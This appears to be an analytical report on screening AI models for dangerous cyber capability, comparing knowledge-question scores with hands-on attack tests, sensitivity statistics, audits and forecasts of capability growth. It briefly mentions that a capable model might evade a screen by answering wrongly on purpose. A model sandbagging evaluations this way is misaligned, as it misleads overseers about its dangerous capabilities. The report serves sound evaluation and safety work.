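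In the example, this amounts to valuing a miss at about $400,000. The high and middle cut-offs tie with an index of 0.6, while the low cut-off has an index of only 0.39. But the low cut-off is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss would cost $10 million. Smits adds that decision-makers don't need an exact cost ratio and can start by judging which error is more important to avoid. For dangerous AI models, that error is clearly a miss.

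#### What saturation does

Lowering the cut-off is useful only if dangerous and safe models tend to get different scores. On a saturated test, both groups score near the top. To keep catching 90% of the dangerous models, the evaluator may then need a cut-off below most of the safe models' scores, which reduces specificity to, say, 20%. The screen would flag 161 of the 200 models, and the programme would cost $3.23 million. The screen would still miss one dangerous model, but the saving and the break-even loss would both shrink from $2.67 million to $770,000.

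In the worst case, the scores are unrelated to danger, and the evaluator has to flag 90% of all models to catch 90% of the dangerous ones. This saves $390,000 by excusing 20 models from further testing, effectively at random, and the negative predictive value drops to 95%, the same as for flagging nothing. Raising the cut-off would save more money but miss more dangerous models.

### Too few dangerous models to count

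The sensitivity in the example so far was an assumption. Measuring it requires a good number of models that are definitely above the capability threshold, and there are very few. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, so even this model may not have reached it. OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical until Astra in September.

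Suppose a screen has caught every dangerous model so far. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* models in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to calculate how common a side effect might still be when none of *n* patients has had it. The upper limit is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With misses in place of side effects, the same formula gives the lowest sensitivity that a perfect record leaves plausible:

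| Dangerous models tested, all caught | Lowest plausible sensitivity, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To claim a sensitivity of at least 95%, an evaluator needs the screen to catch all 59 of 59 models that it should flag. A screen with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time, so a perfect record makes a lower sensitivity unlikely. If the screen misses one model, it needs to catch 92 out of 93. A screen that flagged Astra when it was the only model with a Critical rating would have caught one out of one, which is compatible with a sensitivity of 5%. Carter and Woolson repeat a warning by the statistician Thomas Louis that seeing no misses in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

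In the running example, the screen caught 9 out of 10. Without other evidence, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 61%, which would lower the break-even loss from $2.67 million to about $700,000. An evaluator could therefore reach a different decision about whether to screen at all from the same data, depending on the sensitivity they assume.

Regulators of medical tests also have to decide how many cases are enough, though they have far more to draw on. In *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity*, Sammut-Powell, Reynard and colleagues (2022) studied how many confirmed infections a COVID-19 test should have to detect before approval. They used a different statistical method and tried sample sizes in steps of ten. They found that if a test detected all of 60 infections, there was a 95% probability that its sensitivity was at least 95%.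 The UK's emergency route required only 30 positive cases. Even if a test detected all 30, there was still about a one in ten chance that its true sensitivity was below 93%. The UK asked for 150 positive cases for tests used in travel, and the World Health Organization suggested 250.

No one can assemble 250 AI models above the Critical threshold. Evaluators could instead choose an easier target that many more models can meet, such as solving a moderately difficult capture-the-flag challenge. That would give them enough positive cases, but they would be measuring how well the screen detects moderate ability and would have to assume that it detects dangerous ability equally well.

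#### Models from the same family

The sample is even smaller than it looks because some of the models are related. GPT-5.3-Codex combines the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning ability of GPT-5.2. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have safeguards for High cyber capability, as another member of the GPT-5 series. Related models are likely to do well or badly on the same questions. If a screen catches one of them, it will probably catch the others, so catching the others adds little evidence of its accuracy.

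Survey statisticians have a rough correction for related cases. If *n* cases come in groups of *k*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, they count as about *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent cases. Sixty dangerous models from 12 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, would count as about 20. If the screen flagged all sixty, the result would support a sensitivity of only 86%, instead of the 95% it would support if the models were unrelated.

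Dangerous models from several developers are therefore more useful for measuring a screen's accuracy than the same number from one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that recent gains in cyber capability are not limited to one model family, which should help with such measurement.

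### The misses nobody looks for

A tiered assessment also hides the dangerous models that the screen misses, because only flagged models get a hands-on test. In the example, the evaluator tests the 66 flagged models and finds 9 dangerous ones. The tenth is among the 134 untested models. Based on the tested models alone, the screen appears to have caught 9 out of 9 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 100%. Its specificity appears to be zero, because every safe model that was tested was a false alarm.

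Statisticians call it verification bias when the result of the first test influences who gets the reference test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

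Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 had cancer. If the same proportion of all 400 have cancer, the scan missed 50 cancers. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 detected cancers, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

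Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also picked out patients with worrying symptoms, the 40 biopsied patients would be more likely to have cancer than the rest of the 400, and the correction would overestimate the number of missed cancers. An evaluator who tests a few screened-out AI models because they seem suspicious would overestimate the screen's misses in the same way.

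The corrected figure also depends on a few cases. The sensitivity would be 77% with 2 cancers among the 40 biopsies, 87% with 1, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among its 435 participants would have cut that to 70%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can't measure this uncertainty when the data contain no misses, because the resampled data won't contain any either.

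Large studies can have this problem too. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening test on 5,000 patients and verified the disease status of 10%, mostly those with high scores. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true value was 75%, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 58% to 86%. A study that verified all of its 100 patients would have been about as precise.

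Measuring a screen's accuracy requires testing the models it clears, not just waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. In a large study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that for the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. Using a weaker standard for people with negative results tends to make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A developer would make a similar mistake by counting a cleared model as safe because no one has yet reported an attack with it.

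### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is to give a random sample of the screened-out models a hands-on test anyway. Cronin and Vickers mention this option for medicine but point out that healthy people would undergo unnecessary procedures, with possible complications. Testing AI models puts no patients at risk, and most of the sampled models will be weak and fairly safe to test, so the main drawbacks are the money and staff time required.

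Suppose the evaluator draws 20 of the 134 screened-out models at random and tests them for $400,000. The programme now costs $1.73 million, still less than half the price of testing every model. Each of the 20 represents 134/20 = 6.7 screened-out models. If one of the 20 is dangerous, the evaluator estimates that the screen missed 6.7 dangerous models and has a sensitivity of 9/(9 + 6.7), or 57%. If none is dangerous, the estimates are zero missed models and 100% sensitivity.

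Neither estimate matches the true figures of one miss and 90%. But the sample has a 15% chance of including the one missed model, so over many such audits the average estimate is 0.15 × 6.7 = 1 miss, which is correct. Without an audit, the estimate would be zero every time. Random selection removes the bias, and the remaining problem is chance, which larger samples reduce:

| Screened-out models audited | Total programme cost | Chance of finding the one miss | Most misses still plausible if the audit finds none | Sensitivity in that case |
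|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.73m | 15% | 17 | 35% |
| 40 | $2.13m | 30% | 8 | 53% |
| 67 | $2.67m | 50% | 4 | 69% |
| 100 | $3.33m | 75% | 2 | 82% |

The last two columns use 95% confidence. A small audit can expose a very bad screen. If the screen had missed 18 or more dangerous models, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Establishing that a screen is good requires an audit so large that it eliminates most of the savings from screening.

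Evaluators can learn more from small audits by pooling the results of several rounds. Three rounds like the one in the example, each with an audit of 20 that finds nothing, would raise the lowest plausible sensitivity from 35% to about 60%. This works only if the screen, the cut-off and the kinds of model stay much the same, which is hard to ensure when developers release new models every few months.

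Evaluators can also audit some groups more heavily than others. Say 34 of the screened-out models scored just below the cut-off and the other 100 scored well below it. The evaluator might test 17 from the first group and 10 from the second, for $540,000. Each dangerous model found in the first group would then count as two misses, and each one in the second as ten. Testing a larger share of the first group focuses the audit where misses are probably most common. The second group still needs some tests because a capable model can also score very low, for example by answering wrongly on purpose.

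## Do question scores predict hands-on attack performance?

A knowledge test works as a screen only if models that are better at attacking also score higher on it, at least roughly. The test can still work if a model answers 70% of security questions but solves 20% of hands-on challenges, as long as weaker attackers reliably answer fewer questions. The two comparisons below between security questions and hands-on tests cover only four models each, and their results conflict. Broader mixes of questions have predicted other kinds of agent work fairly well, but the main study of them included no cyberattacks.

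### Four models with both scores

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four open-weight models' scores on the security questions from WMDP and on three hands-on tests. One is Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta tested before releasing it. The others are Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

Cybench, the best known of the three, is a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Meta used a simple agent with only a command line and Python. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

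| Model | WMDP security questions | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) | Hack The Box steps completed | Exploit challenges solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

The models' order on Cybench is almost the reverse of their order on the questions. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.95, on a scale where 1 means they are identical, around 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

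With so few models, the near-reversal in ranking could easily be luck. If the two tests were unrelated, an order this close to a full reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve. Llama solved 7 Cybench challenges and gpt-oss solved 11, a difference of 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. Llama's question score was about 9 points higher than gpt-oss's, which is six times the standard error of that difference. Llama is therefore almost certainly better at answering the questions, but this gave it no visible advantage on Cybench.

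Refusals may also have lowered gpt-oss's score. Meta noticed that the model sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps. This may help explain why it solved none of the eight hardest challenges, while the other three models solved one each. If so, gpt-oss is capable of solving more than the 11 challenges it solved, and the reversal would be even clearer without the refusals.

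On Hack The Box, by contrast, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Hack The Box is an online platform where people practise breaking into virtual machines, and Meta tested the models on ten of them. No model fully compromised any machine, but the models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average.

The difference may come from how much help the models received. On Hack The Box, Meta told the agent what types of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete. When the agent failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result so it could go on to the next. For instance, if it couldn't find the vulnerable function in a web service, it got the function's name and could start on the exploit. This made each step a bit like a separate question. The models had no such help on Cybench. Perhaps security knowledge helps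 with single steps, while finishing an attack depends more on planning and recovering from mistakes. But refusals could also have lowered gpt-oss's share of steps, and four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

#### A cut-off at 65%

An evaluator using a 65% cut-off would have sent Llama and Qwen3-Coder to hands-on testing, but not CWM or gpt-oss. The models tested would have included the one with the fewest Cybench solutions and left out the one with the most.

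These results don't show that any of the four models exceeds a capability threshold, so calculating the screen's accuracy requires an easier target. If the target is solving at least 10 Cybench challenges, three models can do it, and the screen flags only one of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flags Llama, the only model that can't, so its specificity is zero. If the target is instead completing at least half of the Hack The Box steps, the same cut-off classifies all four models correctly.

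Lowering the cut-off to 60% would catch every model that meets either target, but it would also flag all four models, so the screen would save no hands-on testing. Before choosing a cut-off, the evaluator must decide which hands-on test is closer to the capability threshold. Neither test comes near Meta's threshold of a full network compromise, but Cybench is arguably the better stand-in because the agent has to finish without help.

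### The gap between knowing and doing

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) makes a stronger case against question scores. It is by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. The benchmark combines security questions with capture-the-flag challenges, small cyber ranges and contests in which two teams of agents attack each other while defending their own machines. Models scored about 70% or more on the knowledge measures but only 20% to 40% in the multi-step contests. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend.

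The lower figure is the share of machines on which a model beat another model in a 20-minute match. GPT-5, for example, won on four of ten machines against the company's own model, alias1, lost on two and tied on four. Two equally good opponents that tie on 40% of machines can each expect to win only 30%, however skilled they are, so a win rate of 30% doesn't mean that a model fails at 70% of attacks. CAIBench's other hands-on tests measure success directly, and in those the models solved 10% to 46% of the Cybench challenges and 30% to 60% of the cyber range exercises, still well below their question scores.

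The questions' value as a screen depends less on a gap like this than on whether the models that know more also attack better. An easy exam and a hard one can rank students in the same order. Four models in CAIBench have scores on both kinds of test. SecEval and CyberMetric are general security question sets, and the two parts of CTIBench test knowledge of cyber threats and reasoning about them.

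| Model | SecEval | CTIBench knowledge | CTIBench reasoning | CyberMetric | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 73% | 74% | 89% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 28% |
| alias0 | 78% | 75% | 74% | 88% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 67% | 63% | 88% | 10% |

Each of the four question sets has a rank correlation with Cybench of between 0 and about 0.3. CyberMetric is so saturated that all four models score within two points of each other, although the best solves three times as many Cybench challenges as the worst. GPT-5 scored lowest on three of the question sets and highest on the cyber ranges, at 60%.

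The most informative comparison is between alias0 and alias1, two models from Alias Robotics. The older model, alias0, did at least as well on three of the four question sets, yet alias1 solved more than twice as many Cybench challenges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute this to alias1's better reasoning and planning. Alias Robotics has an interest in its newer model looking good, but this is less of a problem when comparing two of its own models than when comparing its models with competitors'.

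Attack performance also depends on the software around the model. In a separate contest on two easy machines, alias1 in the company's own agent software scored 2.6 times as many points as the next best combination of model and software. Security questions test the model alone, so their scores can't predict differences that come from the agent software. Studies of how well question scores predict attack performance should therefore run all the models in the same software.

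### Predicting agents' scores from a mix of questions

Song and colleagues make the best case for using inexpensive test items to predict scores on expensive agentic benchmarks. Their method, PACE, selects the items that best predict a model's score on the target benchmark, whatever the items are about. It chooses from nearly 60,000 items in 19 benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, planning, coding and visual puzzles. There are four target benchmarks. Three involve software engineering, and the fourth, GAIA, consists of research questions that require web browsing and other tools.

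Song and colleagues had results for 14 models on all of these. For each target, the procedure works like this:

1. Set one model aside, so that its results can't influence the choice of items or the formula.
2. Choose 100 items using the other 13 models. Some get in because the models that do well on them also tend to do well on the target. For the rest, the method multiplies this correlation by a measure of how much the item contributes to the main differences between models across the whole pool.
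3. Fit a regression. This finds a weight for each item so that the weighted sum of a model's item scores, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀, comes close to its known score on the target.
4. Give the 100 items to the model from step 1 and use the formula to predict its score.
5. Repeat the whole process 14 times, leaving out a different model each time, and compare the predictions with the real scores.

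Leaving a model out is essential because 100 weights can fit 13 scores perfectly without having any predictive value. Song and colleagues show this with the lasso, a standard method that chooses items and weights in one step. When fitted to all 14 models, it reproduced their scores on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-repair benchmark, almost exactly. For models left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 1.00 to 0.15. PACE reduces this problem by choosing the items before fitting the weights and by repeatedly resampling the agentic tasks so that the regression accounts for noise in the scores.

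| Target | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

An evaluator would have to spend about 100 times as much to predict this well by running a random sample of the agentic tasks. Even with only 25 items, the test's average rank correlation is 0.83. Song and colleagues suggest using the method as a screen to decide which models are worth a full agentic evaluation.

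A small error isn't enough for that purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by only 2.1 points on average, the smallest error of the four, but they put about one pair of models in five in the wrong order. The models' real scores were close together, so even small errors could change their order. An evaluator would have the same difficulty separating models just above a capability threshold from those just below it.

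#### Which items PACE chose

Of the 400 items chosen for the four targets, 260 came from three benchmarks: 122 from PlanBench, a set of planning problems; 84 from VisualWebBench, which asks about images of web pages; and 54 from VisualPuzzles. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 items came from the two visual benchmarks, although its bug-repair tasks involve only text.

Coding items played a smaller part in that selection than one might expect. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already solve them, so they did little to distinguish between models. The chosen items seem to work mainly because they separate strong models from slightly weaker ones. This fits the idea that many different skills depend on a general ability, which a hard item on almost any subject can partly measure.

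Some items were probably selected by luck. An item unrelated to the target would still have roughly a one in a thousand chance of showing a rank correlation of 0.8 or stronger across 13 models, so a pool of nearly 60,000 items could produce dozens of strong but meaningless correlations. Testing on left-out models keeps such items from inflating the reported accuracy, but it doesn't remove them from the selection.

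#### Would it work for cyberattacks?

PACE's 19 sources and four targets include no security benchmark. Attacking a network requires many of the same abilities as repairing software, such as planning, running commands and correcting mistakes. This is a reason to expect the method to carry over to attacks, but someone still has to test it.

The 14 models are also a narrow group. They come from eight developers, and 11 have at least one related model in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When the procedure leaves out one of these, it can still use data from a related model. A harder and more realistic test would leave out all of a developer's models at once.

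New models are the biggest difficulty. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a model differs from those used to fit the formula, and they recommend refreshing the set regularly. Evaluators need a cyber screen to catch exactly these unusual models. Anthropic found a jump in capability with ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every Claude model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next stage of the exploit. Because all earlier models scored zero on that stage, a formula fitted to them would have predicted zero for Opus 4.6 too.

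Evaluators who need more accurate rankings can also save money on the hands-on test itself. Shi and colleagues trained a program on old agent runs to stop a new run once it is almost certain to succeed or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the number of steps by 26% and ranked 16 agents almost exactly as the full runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.991. But the evaluator still has to build the test environment and pay for most of each run. The method saves roughly a quarter to a third of the cost, compared with about 99% for PACE.

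### A forecast of Cybench scores

An earlier study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), used general ability to predict how the best future models would do on three agentic benchmarks, including Cybench, a hands-on cyber test. It measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

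The forecast uses a straight line to relate the release dates of the leading models to their Arena ratings, and an S-shaped curve to relate those ratings to Cybench scores. The curve is flat at both ends because scores must stay between 0% and 100%. Pimpale and colleagues fitted it to 17 models that they had run on Cybench with a simple agent. They also made a second version that added the best published results from other teams, whose agents were usually better.

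A check before the forecasting compared how well various measures predicted the scores of 38 models on six question benchmarks. A single score summarising a model's results on the other benchmarks had a typical error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for the Arena rating, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for the release date. This suggests that even a rough measurement of ability is a better basis for screening than the compute figures that regulators start from. But the check only covered question benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well any of these measures predicts agentic scores.

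For January 2026, the forecast was a Cybench score of 55% with a simple agent and 66% with a better one. It put the date for reaching 90% at around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Progress was faster than that:

| Model | Release | Cybench score with one attempt per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% |
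| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% |

These scores are from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 beat the January forecast by 16 points and arrived two months early. Opus 4.6 passed 90% about ten months before the predicted date and two months before the earliest date in the interval. It solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 challenges on it, but its one-attempt score would still be 86% if the other three counted as failures.

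The result is similar for the simple-agent forecast. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, four months before Pimpale and colleagues expected that score.

The error could lie in either link, from date to general ability or from general ability to Cybench score, so it doesn't establish that general ability is a poor predictor of hacking. General ability may have risen faster than the straight line predicted. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might happen, because most of their models predated the training methods that teach models to reason at length before answering. An evaluator who screens a finished model can measure its general ability directly instead of predicting it from the date. Someone could find out which link failed by putting the newer models' actual Arena ratings into the old curve and comparing the Cybench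 scores it predicts with the real ones.

#### General progress or special training?

*Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the skill of Anthropic's models at capture-the-flag challenges as a by-product of making them more useful in general. The system card for Opus 4.5 similarly describes that model's cyber gains as in line with its general progress in coding and long tasks. If cyber skill does follow from general ability, Microsoft's choice of general benchmarks for its first tier makes sense. But this explanation is Anthropic's judgment about its own models, without a statistical test to support it.

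Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception. A small team at Anthropic trained it specifically to find and patch vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. With ten attempts per challenge, it solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released seven months earlier. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gain came from this training. General benchmarks might miss the effect of such training, while a good set of security questions would have some chance of detecting it.

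#### How exact is the hands-on score?

Hands-on scores also vary for reasons unrelated to ability. Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench in its own system card and 79% in the one for Opus 4.6. It scored 89% in a later comparison, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran a different number of challenges each time. A knowledge test can't be expected to predict a hands-on score to within 2 or 3 points if that score can move by 10 points when the company repeats the test.

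In the same digest, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on Cybench, so it can no longer show which of the strongest models is the better attacker. A new study would need a harder hands-on test to compare them.

### Which is the better predictor?

Current evidence suggests that general ability predicts hands-on performance better than security knowledge does, but this is far from proven. In two groups of four models, the relationship between security question scores and hands-on scores ranged from almost perfectly inverse to fairly good agreement, depending on the hands-on test. Measures of general ability accurately predicted how 14 models performed on related kinds of agent work, and Anthropic attributes a rapid rise in Cybench scores largely to general progress. Within general ability, the evidence is stronger for planning and reasoning than for coding, at least among strong models,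 because most of those can already solve the standard coding problems.

None of this work compares security question scores with general benchmark scores as predictors of hands-on results for the same models and attacks. A study that did so would collect all three for each model, then predict the hands-on results from the security questions alone, from the general benchmarks alone and from both together. If adding the security questions to the general benchmarks didn't improve the predictions, evaluators could leave the questions out of the screen.

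The number of models matters a great deal. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.8 between a question score and a hands-on score. This is roughly how far the true correlation could be from that figure:

| Models in the study | Plausible range for the true correlation (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 14 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

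Thirty models would be a reasonable minimum, and more would be better because related models add less evidence than unrelated ones. The models should come from many developers, include some trained specifically for cyber tasks, and all use the same agent software with the same number of attempts. Where possible, the evaluators should use versions that don't refuse, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of skill. The study should also report how well each predictor sorts the models close to the capability threshold, because almost any test can separate very weak models from very strong ones, and that alone could produce a high correlation.

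Part of the data already exists. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page gives the results of eight models on each of the 40 challenges, with partial credit for solving some of the steps. If those models are still available, running the WMDP security questions on all eight would cost about $100 at the price per question given earlier. Eight models would leave a wide margin of error, but that is twice as many as in Meta's comparison or CAIBench's.

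## Can question scores warn that a dangerous capability is coming?

A test can sort existing models well and still give no early warning of a dangerous capability. For example, asking every model to break into a well-defended network would sort them almost perfectly, but the first model to pass would already be dangerous.

A warning score has to rise early enough for people to prepare but stay below the alert level while the danger is distant, because people stop acting on an alarm that goes off for every new model. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists ignored warnings among the ways testing can fail. It describes developers who, under a tight deadline, dismiss early warnings as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

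The lead time is the time between the signal and the arrival of the capability. If an evaluator tests every *m* months, up to *m* months can pass before anyone sees the signal. If preparations then take *r* months, the lead time has to be at least *m* + *r*. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its latest cyber range. An evaluator who tests every three months would need a lead time of eight months to have a similar range ready.

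### When the scores rose and when the attacks came

Few WMDP security scores for leading models are public, but two show roughly how much scores have risen. GPT-4 answered 51.8% of the questions correctly in early 2024. Grok 4 answered 79% correctly in August 2025, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and solved 43% of the Cybench challenges. An alert set at 50% would have gone off by March 2024, and one set at 75% by August 2025.

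| Hands-on milestone | Model | Date | After a 50% alert | After a 75% alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 23 months | 6 months |
| The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 25 months | 8 months |
| Cooling Tower, another AISI range | A newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 26 months | 9 months |
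| Zero Energy, a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 months | 13 months |

The last date is the model's release date, because AISI did not publish the result until December. The lead times are minimums, because another model may have reached 50% or 75% earlier.

These milestones differ greatly in difficulty. A Cybench challenge is a single puzzle, while The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines and requires the agent to steal credentials and move through the network to a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

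The 50% alert would have come too early. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that models at that point completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. A developer who responded by building safeguards against automated network attacks would have built them two years before the danger arose.

The 75% alert looks much better, but only in hindsight. In August 2025 nobody had a particular reason to choose 75%, and nobody could tell from the score whether the next step was eight months or three years away. xAI judged that Grok 4 was still weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack, and that its basic policy of instructing the model to refuse clearly harmful requests was enough protection against cyber misuse. Li and colleagues had expected such cases, and wrote that a model with a high WMDP score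 isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may lack the reasoning needed to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps.

After August 2025 the score had little room to rise. Grok 4 could have gained at most 21 points, while models went from solving under half of Cybench to taking over whole networks. The same improvement in ability also adds fewer points when the score is already high. On the S-shaped curve that testers commonly use to relate ability to scores, an improvement that lifts a score from 50% to 60% lifts a score of 90% only to 93%.

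Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite fit this pattern. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model scores above 85% on two sets of security questions, about the same as Amazon's earlier flagships, but scores 7.5% higher than Nova 1.0 Pro on Cybench. If that means percentage points, the difference is three challenges out of 40, which could easily be luck.

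Two scores from two developers are weak evidence for a timeline, and developers may not publish more. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists two hands-on tests under cyber capabilities and WMDP under biology and chemistry. Evaluators could still get earlier scores cheaply by running the questions on every older model that remains available.

The precedent from biology is somewhat more encouraging. Models overtook experts with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and in late 2024 AISI first saw models write experimental protocols that it judged accurate. Knowledge came first there too, by less than a year. But this is one case in another field, and the questions were harder to guess than multiple-choice ones.

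### How fast the later steps came

AISI tracks hands-on progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It assigns each task in a suite of short, self-contained hacking problems the time that a human expert would need, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to work out the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

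In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive cyber tasks with ten professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

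Models soon outpaced even the faster trend. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, a doubling every 4.7 months would take 23 months to reach eight hours, in August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but these are unlikely to explain a 15-month error. AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It can hardly settle the question with this suite, because the longest task takes 12 hours and the best models now solve nearly everything.

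The change on Zero Energy was even more abrupt. AISI built this range with the security firm SpecterOps to follow many of the best practices in cyber defence, and it left no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its own. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

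AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than intended. The result may overstate what the models could do to a defended company, but it still surprised AISI, which built the test. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

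An evaluator who looked only at whether models completed Zero Energy would have seen 0% for July's model and 100% for September's.

### Testing intervals and safety margins

If ability doubles every *d* months and an evaluator tests every *m* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) between tests:

| Doubling time | Monthly tests | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
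| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
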